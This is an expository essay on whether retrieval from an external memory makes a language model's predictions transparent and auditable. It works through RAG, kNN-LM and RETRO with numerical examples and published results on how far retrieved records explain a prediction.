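# Does retrieval from an external memory make a model's predictions transparent and auditable?

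## The claim and the five questions it must answer

An ordinary language model predicts from its weights alone, the numbers set during training. A retrieval-augmented model also searches an external memory, a collection of passages or examples stored outside the weights, and uses what it finds. Since about 2020, the designers of such systems have argued that retrieval makes predictions easier to inspect, because anyone who wonders where an answer came from can read the text the model looked up. The strength of this argument depends on how much of a prediction the retrieved text explains.

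### Predicting from weights

When a traveller asks a language model what currency they need in Scotland, the model answers by continuing the text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The currency needed in Scotland is the", the token "pound" might receive a probability of 0.85 and "euro" 0.03, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

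The model computes those probabilities using its weights, and a large model has billions of weights. For each stretch of text, a training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. A sentence about Scottish banknotes slightly changes a vast number of weights, and later sentences about cookery and contract law change the same weights again. The final weights contain no record of how much each sentence contributed to them. The 0.85 for "pound" may come partly from guidebooks, price lists, or a general pattern that the parts of the United Kingdom share a currency.

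Researchers call the knowledge a model stores in its weights parametric knowledge. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes tracing an output back to particular training texts as non-trivial. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the source of knowledge in weights as difficult to trace.

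### Adding an external memory

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design that gave the field its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG. Its external memory was the English Wikipedia of December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. Each passage is a record, or one item in the memory.

Before any question arrives, a neural network turns every record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text in such a way that similar texts lie close together. When the traveller's question comes in, a second network turns it into an embedding of the same length. The retriever, the component that selects records, multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. A high total means a close match. The retriever passes the best five or ten records to the generator, a language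 model that reads the question together with each record and computes the probability of an answer. The system then combines the results:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(record | question) × P(answer | question, record)

The sum has one term for each retrieved record, and the first factor in each term is the retriever's score for that record, rescaled so that the scores add up to one. Suppose the retriever returns two records, a page on Scottish banknotes with a rescaled score of 0.6 and a guide to Edinburgh with 0.4. If the generator gives "pound" a probability of 0.95 given the first record and 0.80 given the second, the system's probability for "pound" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.57 + 0.32 = 0.89. Anyone with access to the calculation can see that the banknote page contributes more to the sum.

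Most systems now use a simpler arrangement, in which developers paste the retrieved text into an existing language model's input next to the question. Asai and colleagues trace the shift to this arrangement, and *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the standard pipeline. Some retrievers compare embeddings, some score records by the words they share with the question, and some do both. The calculation is no longer a sum with a separate term for each record, because the generator processes all the records at once and its layers mix them with the question and with one another.

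### The claim as its proponents made it

Kelvin Guu and four colleagues made an early version of the claim in *REALM* (2020), which introduced a language model trained together with its retriever. They objected that ordinary models store knowledge implicitly in their parameters, and proposed using retrieval to capture it "in a more modular and interpretable way". Three months later, Lewis and colleagues named provenance for a model's decisions as an open research problem and wrote that in a model with an external memory "accessed knowledge can be inspected and interpreted". This wording covers which knowledge the model accessed, but not what the model did with it. They added that people can read the memory, which gives the model "a form of interpretability", and can also write to it, which lets them update the model by changing a document.

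Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) made the strongest claim in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, which introduced RETRO, a DeepMind model that reads passages from a very large database as it writes. They observed that the outputs of large models are difficult to interpret, but that with retrieval "one can directly visualise or modify the neighbours that are being used", where "neighbours" means the retrieved passages. As support, they printed examples that they believed showed "more transparent outputs". They also warned that the way a retriever selects documents can add its own bias.

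*Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) presented a question-answering model with a replaceable memory. It listed interpretability among the "established advantages" of such designs, citing REALM, RAG and RETRO. Those papers had argued for the advantage and illustrated it, but their illustrations do not test whether a reader can work out from the retrieved passages why the model gave its answer.

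In a position paper with "attributable" in its title, Asai and colleagues urged the field to replace purely parametric models. Their main argument was that retrieved results help practitioners check whether an output is correct. They conceded that adding retrieved text to the start of a model's input produces only shallow interaction between retriever and model, and often leads to statements that the text does not support. The claim is still current. Sunil and colleagues write that users can trace generated content back to specific source documents, though they also list lack of interpretability as a limitation of present systems.

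These statements mix two benefits, being able to check an answer and being able to explain why the model gave it. A traveller who opens a retrieved page and finds that Scotland uses the pound has checked the answer, but a page from a search engine would work just as well, even if the model never used it. Explaining the prediction is harder because it requires the page to have helped cause the answer. The word "used" makes the RETRO statement a claim of this second, causal kind.

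### Five questions

The causal claim breaks up into five questions, which apply to any system that retrieves:

- Provenance: which records did the system retrieve, and where did they come from?
- Selection: why did the retriever choose those records and not others?
- Contribution: how much did each retrieved record add to the prediction?
- Counterfactual dependence: would the prediction change if someone edited or removed a record?
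- Completeness: do the retrieved records account for the prediction, or did parametric knowledge also shape it?

A system can answer the first question, about provenance, and fail the other four. Suppose a travel company runs an assistant over its own guidebooks. A traveller asks about Scotland, and the assistant replies "You need pounds sterling" and links to five pages, each with its author and date. The top link is a guide to Edinburgh that mentions the pound once in passing, and the traveller cannot tell why it ranked above the company's page on Scottish banknotes, or whether the answer came from one page or all five. An editor who is about to delete the Edinburgh guide cannot tell whether deleting it will change the answer. The model may also have had the answer in its weights already, in which case it would have given the same reply with an empty memory.

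Published sample answers document the last possibility for this question. Lewis and colleagues printed several answers to "what currency needed in scotland", some from their retrieval system and one from BART, the kind of model they used as the generator. BART also answered pound sterling, without any external memory.

Selection is hard to explain because embeddings measure similarity, which depends more on topic than on truth. A page that correctly gives Scotland's currency as the pound and a page that mistakenly gives it as the euro are about the same thing. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) notes that passages with conflicting claims may receive similar scores. As recently as 2025, a survey by Ni, Liu and colleagues, *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, found no dedicated work on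 explaining retrieval inside such systems. Later that year, *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems* (2025) proposed separate explanations for why the retriever fetched a document and why the generator wrote what it did. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) traced the scores of two embedding retrievers back to individual words. Their results suggest that even these retrievers pick documents largely because the documents contain words from the query.

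The same study measured contribution using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. The procedure runs the generator with different subsets of the retrieved documents and averages the change each document makes when added to a subset. Suppose a small model gives "pound" a probability of 0.3 with no documents and 0.9 with the banknote page, the Edinburgh guide, or both. Whichever document is added first raises the probability by 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.3, the average of 0.6 and 0. The two values sum to 0.6, the whole improvement over the model without documents.

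Randl and colleagues applied this to three openly available generators with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using samples of 100 or 200 questions from each of three collections. The generators often did not use the retriever's top-ranked document, or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one. In some set-ups, such mismatches affected over 70 per cent of the questions. These models are small by current standards, and the rate varied with the model and the setting. Even so, the results show that a document's rank is not a reliable guide to its contribution to the answer, and the top-ranked document may have contributed nothing.

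The two-page example also shows that contribution differs from counterfactual dependence. Each page contributes 0.3, but removing either one leaves the probability at 0.9 because the other still supplies the fact. Only removing both would lower it. Someone who must repair a system often needs to know about counterfactual dependence. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) describes a clinic whose assistant recommends an unsafe treatment for Long COVID whenever its sources include one particular document. A curator who learns that rule knows which document to examine.

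There is good evidence that retrieved records can determine a model's answers. Lewis and colleagues took 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked their system who held each one. The system named 70 per cent of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 Wikipedia as its memory, and 68 per cent of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 Wikipedia. When memory and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12 per cent or less. The weights were the same throughout, so the change of memory caused the difference. This shows that the system's answers depend on its records in general. But because the experiment replaced the whole memory at once and measured accuracy across all the offices, it does not show which record, if any, a given answer depended on.

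The same paper contains early signs that retrieved documents do not fully account for the system's output. On a standard set of search questions, the system answered 11.8 per cent correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer. In another test, it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, and the researchers tracked each document's share in the calculation for every token. A document that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* dominated as the system began the title, but the shares evened out after the title's first token. When the researchers gave BART alone the opening words "The Sun", it completed the title from its weights. The document had steered the sentence towards the book, and the model's weights had supplied the rest of the title. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024), a study of Atlas, likewise found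 that the model relied sometimes on its weights and sometimes on the retrieved text.

For the same reason, even the explicit sum in the original RAG design can overstate how much the retrieved records contributed. In the example above, the banknote page had a share of 0.57 in a total of 0.89. If the model would have given "pound" a probability of 0.85 from its weights alone, the two records together raised that probability by only 0.04, far less than their shares in the sum suggest.

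### Transparency and auditability

The claim also mixes two standards. A system is transparent if a person can see what produced its output. It is auditable if an outsider with suitable access can check how the output was produced, correct the cause of an error and assign responsibility for it. A system can meet either standard without the other. An assistant that logs every retrieved record but displays only a short answer may be auditable without being transparent to its users. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of how people judge such answers, describes this situation as common, with users increasingly receiving a few sentences and no view of the sources behind them. Conversely, a website might show its sources beside each answer but overwrite the pages a week later. Its users could see the evidence at the time, but a later auditor would find different text.

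*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) lists that second failure among several that retrieval does not prevent, along with conclusions that the retrieved passages do not support. To reconstruct an answer, an auditor would need the memory as it stood at the time, the retriever version, the exact text given to the generator, and the generator itself, to rerun it with a record removed. Ordinary systems are not designed for this. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026), a paper on tax documents, notes that developers design standard pipelines for relevance and fluency, and that the answers may not indicate which source supports which statement.

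Where an answer combines several sources, a list of them is not enough for an audit either. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) treats auditability as a matter of complete paths from each claim to its evidence. Its illustration has a research agent that reads four sources and writes three claims, of which only one holds up. If the record merely connects sources to claims, the contradictions between them stay hidden. They come to light once the record includes the intermediate inferences. (Whether a cited source also helped to cause the statement beside it is the problem of citation faithfulness, which has a literature of its own.)

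Responsibility is a question about people. Ni and colleagues define accountability as the ability to determine whether outputs meet agreed standards and to identify who is responsible when they do not. If the travel assistant wrongly tells a customer to bring euros, the fault may lie with whoever wrote the guide, the editor who loaded an outdated page, the team that tuned the retriever or the model's supplier. A link to the guide suggests that its writer is at fault, but judging whether that is fair requires answers about selection, dependence and completeness.

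### Whose text is in the memory

What a retrieved record can explain also depends on whether the model trained on it. Some research models, such as kNN-LM and RETRO, search their own training data. kNN-LM looks up earlier contexts together with the words that followed them. Today, the memory usually holds documents that the model may never have trained on, such as a company's files or this morning's news.

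A memory of training data contains material the model learned from, so it seems to offer more. But each text can affect a prediction in two ways. It shaped the weights during training, and the retriever may also return it. Deleting the text from the memory prevents retrieval but doesn't remove its effect on the weights. Borgeaud and colleagues proposed deleting retrievable data as a step towards protecting privacy. To guarantee that no private information remained in the weights, they looked to differential privacy, a special method of training.

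Retrieving a text can improve a model's predictions considerably even when the model has already trained on it. Singh and colleagues trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and, for the larger ones, compared a memory of documents withheld from training with a memory of documents the model had already trained on. Retrieving the familiar documents gave 72 to 92 per cent of the benefit of retrieving the new ones. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, also found significant gains in accuracy when models retrieved from standard pretraining datasets, and concluded that training does not extract all the information in them. The weights have still absorbed part of such a text, and the retrieval record does not show how much of its effect came from training and how much from retrieval.

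It is easier to separate what came from the documents from what came from the weights when the model has never seen the documents. If the travel company's guide gives the price of a tour that began last week, the weights cannot contain that price, so a correct answer very probably came from the guide. But the retrieval record explains only where the price came from. The model's wording, its reading of the question and its tendency to rely on the guide all come from the weights, and the record doesn't show which training data shaped them.

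## kNN-LM: predictions computed partly from training examples

kNN-LM gives the claim about transparency its best case. Part of every prediction is a weighted tally of training examples, and anyone with access to the calculation can read the examples and see how much each one counted. The approach has a precedent in image recognition, where its designers presented it as a way to make neural networks easier to interpret.

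### Neighbours as explanations

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new item by finding the most similar items in a labelled collection and using their most common label. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, built such a classifier from an ordinary image-recognition network. The network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers that represents the image. For a new image, the method finds the 75 training images with the closest lists at each layer. It then predicts the most common label among the neighbours from all the layers. The method classified 99.1 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.2 per cent for the network alone.

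Papernot and McDaniel argued that the neighbours explain a prediction in terms people can understand, because they are pictures, not internal numbers. In their example, a popular network labels a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Earlier researchers had used the photograph to study the network's biases. The ten closest training images in the basketball class showed seven black and three white players, often with the ball in the air near the top of the picture. Papernot and McDaniel conjectured that the ball had influenced the label. When they cropped the ball out of the photograph, the label changed to "racket" and the new neighbours showed white tennis players on green lawns.

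The neighbours led to a hypothesis, but testing it required a changed photograph. The basketball pictures resembled the original in skin colour, clothing and arm position as well as in the ball, and we cannot tell from a list of neighbours which of these resemblances mattered. The same problem arises with text.

### How kNN-LM makes a prediction

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced kNN-LM, which applies a similar method to language. They started from a trained language model with 247 million parameters, the base model. Without changing its weights, they ran its training text (WikiText-103, 103 million words of Wikipedia) through it once more and stored a record for every word. The record's key is the context embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that the model computes from the text before the word, and its value is the word itself. Developers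 can trace each record back to its place in the text.

To predict the next word of a new text, the base model computes its usual probabilities, p_LM, and an embedding of the context. The retriever then finds the 1,024 records whose keys lie closest to that embedding. It measures distance by subtracting the two lists number by number, squaring the differences and adding them up. The software turns the distances into weights that add up to one:

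weight of record i = exp(−distance of record i) / Σ exp(−distance of each retrieved record)

The memory's probability for a word, p_kNN, is the total weight of the retrieved records that have this word as their value. A word that none of them contains gets zero. Finally, the system mixes the two sets of probabilities:

p(word) = λ · p_kNN(word) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(word)

The number λ is the weight given to the memory's predictions. Khandelwal and colleagues tuned it on separate text and found that 0.25 worked best for WikiText-103, so the memory supplies a quarter of the mixture and the base model three quarters.

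Suppose the retriever finds three records for "The currency needed in Scotland is the", at distances 1, 2 and 3, with the next words "pound", "euro" and "pound". The exponentials of the negative distances are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The memory therefore gives "pound" a probability of 0.665 + 0.090 = 0.755. If the base model gives it 0.85, the mixture is 0.25 × 0.755 + 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.826, so the memory slightly lowers the probability. Each extra unit of distance divides a record's weight by about 2.7, so one record that is much closer than the rest can outweigh a thousand others.

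The memory lowered the model's perplexity on the WikiText-103 test set from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the base model had already trained on every word in the memory. A perplexity of 18.65 means roughly that the model was as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among 18.65 equally likely words.

### Two predictions and their records

One of the test passages in Khandelwal and colleagues' paper comes from an article about the Natives, a New Zealand rugby team that Joseph Warbrick organised in the 1880s. It breaks off at "Having made a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". The base model gave this word a probability of 0.124, while the memory gave it 0.998. With λ = 0.25, the mixture is

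0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124 = 0.2495 + 0.0930 = 0.3425

The memory therefore supplied about 73 per cent of the final probability. Nearly all of that came from one training sentence, whose record had a weight of 0.998. The sentence describes Warbrick as the captain of the same team and uses the phrase "had a lasting impact on the development" about him. Other retrieved records also end in "impact on the", but the next one in the printed list, about an Australian club called Glebe, had a weight of 0.00012.

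The record leads to a particular sentence and, unlike a list of sources, gives that sentence a number that is used directly in computing the prediction. In kNN-LM, the memory's part of the sum contains only stored next words and their weights, whereas in the original RAG design each term was the output of a generator that had mixed a document with knowledge stored in its parameters.

In a less tidy example, a passage about a singer's first operatic role ends with "as Micaela in Bizet's", and the next word is "Carmen". The memory gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.624 and the base model gave it 0.167, so the mixture is 0.156 + 0.125 = 0.281, of which the memory supplied 55 per cent. The top record, a sentence about Mahler bringing new operas to a theatre, contributed 0.356 of the memory's 0.624, and a sentence about another theatre contributed 0.069. The remaining 0.199 came from records that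 the paper does not print. One printed record mentions *Carmen*, but its weight of 0.094 went to "opera" because that is the word that follows "Bizet's" in it.

The weight can be spread much more thinly than this. For a sentence about a mushroom, the four printed records had weights between 0.018 and 0.031 and four different next words, and the other 89 per cent of the weight was spread over up to 1,020 other records. The system repeats the search for every word, so a 100-word answer can draw on as many as 102,400 retrieved records, and an auditor needs some way to choose which to read.

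The examples are also favourable, because Khandelwal and colleagues chose them from cases they had examined by hand in which the memory's probability was much better than the base model's. They do not report how large the memory's share is in a typical prediction, or how often one record dominates, so the 73 per cent for Warbrick may not be typical.

### Removing a record

Because the memory's part is an explicit sum, anyone can delete a record and recalculate the prediction without retraining anything. The result differs from the record's contribution. In the Bizet example, the Mahler sentence contributed 0.25 × 0.356 = 0.089 to the probability of "Carmen". If an editor deletes it, the weights of the remaining records grow so that they again add up to one. The other records for "Carmen" had 0.268 of the remaining 0.644, so the memory's probability becomes 0.268 / 0.644 = 0.416. The mixture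 drops from 0.281 to 0.229, a loss of 0.052, little more than half of what the record had contributed. (This ignores the small effect of the new record that would move into the list of 1,024.)

The outcome is harder to guess for Warbrick. Deleting the one dominant sentence would shift its weight to records that previously had almost none. The probability would fall to the base model's part, 0.093, if none of those records had "development" as the next word, and would stay at 0.343 if they all did. We can't tell from the printed records which is closer, but someone with the memory could find out by running the search again. kNN-LM therefore allows a direct test of counterfactual dependence that takes little compute, provided the question is only about deleting records from the memory.

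### Why the retriever chose those records

kNN-LM ranks stored sentences by the distance between two lists of 1,024 numbers, both produced by the base model. The weights imply that the Glebe sentence was about 9 units further away than the Warbrick sentence, but the calculation does not divide those 9 units among the name, the subject and the phrasing. The Warbrick sentence may well have come first because it is about the same man and the same team. A reader who gives that reason has not tested it, just as Papernot and McDaniel had not tested their explanation about the basketball before they cropped the photograph.

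The learned embedding that kNN-LM uses to compare contexts is hard to explain, but a simpler measure of similarity doesn't work as well. Khandelwal and colleagues mixed the base model with an n-gram model, which predicts the next word by matching the last few words exactly, and perplexity improved by only 0.2 points. They concluded that the learned embedding is needed to recognise similar contexts in different wording.

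A network computes several embeddings, or lists of numbers, on the way to a prediction, and any of them can serve as the key for finding similar examples. Khandelwal and colleagues compared six from the base model's final layers. Perplexity on their development text ranged from 16.06 to 17.14, compared with 17.96 without a memory, and they kept the embedding with the lowest score. The same model and training text therefore allow several rankings of "similar" examples, and the designers picked one because it predicted well.

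The search can also miss close records. Comparing a new context with all 103 million keys takes too long, so the software sorts the keys into 4,096 clusters in advance and searches only the 32 most promising ones. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, compared this approximate search with an exact one, using their own base model and a memory of about 150 million records. The approximate search gave a perplexity of 19.17 and the exact search 19.74.

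Much of this difference came from approximate distances, and it depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the weights favour the closest records. But when Xu and colleagues tuned the temperature for each version, the exact neighbours still did slightly worse than the approximate ones. They suggest that exact search makes the predictions follow the training text too closely, and that a few search errors reduce this effect. The records on the list did enter the sum, so the list reports their contributions correctly. But it is a poor guide to which training examples were most similar, because a closer one may be missing, and the system may predict better without it.

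### The same text in the weights

The base model was trained on WikiText-103, so the sentence about Warbrick's lasting impact may also have raised the probability of 0.124 that the base model itself gave to "development". Finding out by how much would require retraining the model without the sentence, or estimating the sentence's effect with training data attribution. The training text, including this sentence, also shaped the embeddings that determine which records count as close. The figure of 73 per cent therefore covers only what passed through the memory, and the sentence's full effect remains unknown.

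Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether storing the training text in a model's weights could replace the external memory, and found that it could not. They trained a copy of the model without dropout, a technique that discourages memorisation by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. The copy learned to predict every word of its training text, but mixing its probabilities with the base model's improved perplexity by only 0.1 points, compared with 1.9 for the memory.

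Another experiment separates the two routes better. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on a collection of books. Adding a memory built from other books lowered this to 20.47, and the best λ for this kind of use was 0.65. The model had not trained on the book collection, so those books could affect its predictions only through the memory. But its training on Wikipedia still determined which passages in the books counted as similar.

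### Rare words and reasoning

Khandelwal and colleagues thought that the memory helped most with rare patterns, such as names and facts. This would suit an auditor, who is more likely to ask about a name or a date than about a common word. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, tested the idea on rare words and found the opposite. They used GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters that had not been trained on Wikipedia, and re-split WikiText-103 so that the test text contained many rare words. The memory still improved perplexity overall, from 17.30 to 15.68. But for tokens that appeared fewer than about 100,000 times in the memory, it gave the right token a lower probability on average than the base model did.

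The main reason is that the retriever often fails to find the right word. When the right token occurred fewer than ten times in the memory, it was missing from all 1,024 retrieved records more than half of the time. "FreeBSD", the name of an operating system, occurred six times. Where it was the right word, the memory gave it an average probability of 0.029 and the base model gave it 0.320. With λ = 0.25, the combined probability is 0.247, and the memory contributes 3 per cent of that. In one passage about FreeBSD, the next words in the three nearest records were "the", "Perl" and "a". Someone who read those records would learn almost nothing about why the model predicted "FreeBSD", because the prediction came almost entirely from the weights.

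The memory did better on common words. "Song" occurred about 67,000 times, and the memory gave it 0.525, compared with the base model's 0.421. Nishida and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Shufan Wang and others, which found that the memory makes predictions worse for most tokens. Perplexity can still improve because large gains on some tokens outweigh small losses on many.

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested whether lower perplexity leads to better answers. They added memories to three openly available models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A general memory held 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and a second held 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Perplexity fell when the memory matched the test text, for example from 10.63 to 9.74 for Llama 2 on Wikipedia. On simple classification tasks, the memory mostly helped or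 made little difference. On tasks that require reasoning, it usually lowered scores. With the general memory, Llama 2's score on school mathematics problems dropped from 14.8 to 12.1 per cent. There were exceptions, and many of the changes were small.

Readable records help explain these failures. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the base model correctly answered Tesco, but the version with a memory answered Asda. The retrieved records included a news report in which the words "Supermarket giant" come just before "Asda". An editor who saw this record would know what had led to the wrong answer. But the record is accurate, since Asda is a supermarket giant and the sentence does not state which chain is the largest. Correcting the memory would not help, because the error comes from treating the question and the news report as equivalent contexts.

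In another case, the model had to count the instruments of someone who owns three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The base model correctly answered 11. With the mathematics memory it answered 10, and the retrieved records included a sentence about an optimal route with "a total completion time of" 10. The records show where the 10 came from and that nothing like counting instruments produced it. Geng and colleagues found the same pattern behind many correct answers. In one, a model with a memory of mathematics textbooks recognised a positive review because the retrieved passages, though unrelated to the review, happened to contain positive words.

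Better retrieval would solve only part of the problem. Geng and colleagues built special memories that contained the test questions with their answers, so that the right answer was always retrieved. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a collection of questions from search-engine users, rose from 23.6 to 46.4 per cent, which means the system still got more than half of them wrong. An auditor who finds the correct fact among the retrieved records therefore has only weak evidence that the model used it. The models tested are small by today's standards, and Geng and colleagues caution that larger ones may behave differently.

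### Where the improvement comes from

On average, though, the memory improves predictions. Xu and colleagues examined the system's components to test whether this is because the model has access to relevant examples. The best version of the memory lowered their base model's perplexity from 21.75 to 19.10. They noticed that the memory brings in stored examples but also uses a different internal embedding. The base model predicts from the final output of its last layer, while the memory uses an embedding from a step earlier, before the last feed-forward calculation.

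Xu and colleagues therefore kept the different embedding but replaced the stored examples with a matrix of trainable numbers. The matrix has one row for each of the 33,000 tokens in the vocabulary, while the full memory has about 5,000 times as many rows. They trained the matrix to predict the next token from the earlier embedding and mixed its probabilities with the base model's, just as kNN-LM does. Perplexity fell to 20.35, which they put at about 55 per cent of the memory's improvement. No one can read this matrix as a list of examples, because it consists of trained weights like any others.

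In the Warbrick prediction, 0.2495 of the probability came through kNN-LM's memory, and one sentence supplied nearly all of it. But on average, about half of the memory's benefit is available without consulting any stored sentences, which weakens the inference that the model predicts better because it can consult them. That figure is an average over a whole test set, so it gives no estimate for a single prediction, and the Warbrick sentence may have been indispensable. Finding out would require comparing the matrix and the memory on that passage.

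In the same study, perplexity kept falling almost linearly as Xu and colleagues enlarged the memory, and even the last tenth of the records helped. Giving the matrix up to nine rows per token brought no consistent improvement, so the full memory contributed something that their trained substitutes could not match. For GPT-2 models, the improvement from the memory shrank from 2.29 points at 117 million parameters to 0.80 at 774 million, which suggests that stronger models benefit less from it.

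### Successors without readable records

Later work closed the remaining gap by training larger substitutes. In *Memory Decoder*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed p_kNN for every position in a training text, then trained a second network to reproduce those probabilities from the context alone. After training, the system no longer needs the records. It runs the second network beside the base model and mixes their outputs with the kNN-LM formula.

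On WikiText-103, a second network of only 124 million parameters, trained to imitate the searchable memory, did better than the memory itself for all four sizes of GPT-2. The smallest GPT-2 had a perplexity of 24.89 alone, 15.62 with kNN-LM and 13.36 with the imitation. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the imitation learned from a memory built with the largest GPT-2. But learning from the neighbours' probabilities evidently helped, since a network of the same size that Cao and colleagues trained on the same text in the ordinary way, and mixed in similarly, reached only 15.95. The imitation keeps the benefit of the neighbours without the stored records, so readers can no longer see which sentence supported a word.

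The motive was to reduce storage and prediction time. *MLP Memory* (2025), which describes another trained replacement, notes that the memory for WikiText-103 takes up nearly 500 gigabytes even with the smallest GPT-2. Cao and colleagues found that, on a newer model, kNN-LM took 2.17 times as long to make a prediction as the base model alone, while their own network took 1.28 times as long.

*Memory Decoder at Scale* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) extended the method to networks of up to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on neighbours from a collection of 207 billion tokens. Adding the largest network to a base model of 410 million parameters raised its average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.9 to 37.3, about the same as a single model of 12 billion parameters. In a separate check on biology text, a smaller network of this kind gave the same most likely next token as the real neighbours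 in 87 per cent of 1,024 cases.

Wei and colleagues write that their network has stronger "traceability to its training data", but they use the phrase for word-for-word recall rather than provenance. Given the opening of a training example, the network reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7 per cent of cases, against 42.4 per cent for a network with ordinary training. This shows that the network memorised some of its training text. But when it predicts a word in a new sentence, it doesn't list the training examples responsible or how much each contributed.

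Researchers still use the readable version. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) uses it to study whether stored examples help models judge the grammar of sentences with rare words. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses it to trace a generated token back to individual tokens in a source text. The method's fast way of calculating Shapley values works only for nearest-neighbour predictions. Ordinary language models don't make such predictions, so the method uses kNN-LM's memory to produce them.

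## RETRO: a model that reads passages from its training data

kNN-LM's readable sum comes at a price. Its memory can only mix stored next words into the base model's probabilities, and Borgeaud and colleagues objected that this limits the model's ability to reason about what it retrieves. RETRO, the Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer, feeds whole passages into the network instead, so that they can affect the calculation at many points. People can still read the passages, but no number beside a passage tells them how much it counted.

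Borgeaud and colleagues also designed RETRO to use less storage. kNN-LM stores an embedding for every token, which takes 15 terabytes for the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. RETRO stores one for every 64 tokens and needs 215 gigabytes for the same text. This let them search 1.75 trillion tokens when they tested their models, about four times as many as each model trained on. The memory comes from the same collection as the training text, but it includes much that the model never trained on.

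### From a chunk of text to a prediction

The collection, MassiveText, consists of web pages, books, news, Wikipedia articles and computer code. Borgeaud and colleagues cut it into chunks of 64 tokens, roughly 50 English words. Each record holds a chunk, called the neighbour, and the chunk that follows it in the same document, called the continuation. The retriever compares the neighbour with the new text. BERT, an older language model from Google, turns the neighbour into an embedding. BERT is frozen, meaning its weights don't change during RETRO's training.

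RETRO writes a text chunk by chunk. After each chunk, BERT embeds that chunk and the retriever finds the records with the closest embeddings. In training, the retriever returned two records per chunk and skipped any from the document the model was learning to predict, because that document contains the answer. Since BERT never changes, Borgeaud and colleagues could look up every chunk's records before training began.

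The model receives the neighbour and its continuation together, 128 tokens in all, because similar passages tend to continue in similar ways. If the finished chunk ends "The currency needed in Scotland is the" and the retriever finds a guidebook passage with similar wording, the guidebook's next words are a good hint for the model's next words.

A small two-layer network, the encoder, reads each record and represents every token in it as a list of numbers. These numbers also depend on the main network's intermediate results for the finished chunk, so the encoder represents the same guidebook passage differently when the model is writing about banknotes than when it is writing about castles.

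The main network then predicts the next chunk, token by token. In about every third layer, it consults the encoded records through an operation called chunked cross-attention. Let h be the list of numbers that represents the current position in the text, and let Y be a table with one row for each of the 256 tokens in the two records. In its simplest form, the operation computes

CA(h, Y) = softmax(Y K Qᵀ h) Y V

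K, Q and V are tables of weights that RETRO learns in training. The part in brackets gives each retrieved token a score for how well it matches the current position. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The result is a weighted average of the retrieved tokens after V has transformed them, which the network adds to h. The attention is "chunked" because each position uses only the records retrieved for the chunk before it, so the first chunk of a text has no records.

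### Contributions that do not add up

RETRO's formula, like kNN-LM's, computes a weighted average over retrieved items. In kNN-LM, that average is a set of probabilities for the next word and goes straight into the final mixture. RETRO's average is instead a list of numbers that enters the middle of a network, and later layers combine it with everything else they are processing.

Suppose one unit in a later layer outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't. A banknote page adds 0.6 to the input and an Edinburgh guide adds 0.7. Either page alone produces zero, but together they produce 0.3. Removing either page therefore lowers the output by 0.3, and the two effects add up to 0.6, twice the output they are supposed to explain. Shapley values would give each page 0.15, but calculating them takes several runs of the model. A real network has thousands of such units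 in every layer.

An experiment by Borgeaud and colleagues shows the same effect on a larger scale. They trained versions of a 247-million-parameter model with different parts of the records and measured bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text (lower is better). On C4, a collection of web pages, the model scored 0.987 without retrieval, 0.950 with only the neighbours, 0.895 with only the continuations and 0.822 with both. Neighbours alone lowered the score by 0.037 and continuations alone by 0.092, which sum to 0.129, but both together lowered it by 0.165. The extra 0.036 depends on the model having both halves of the record, so it can't be attributed to either one.

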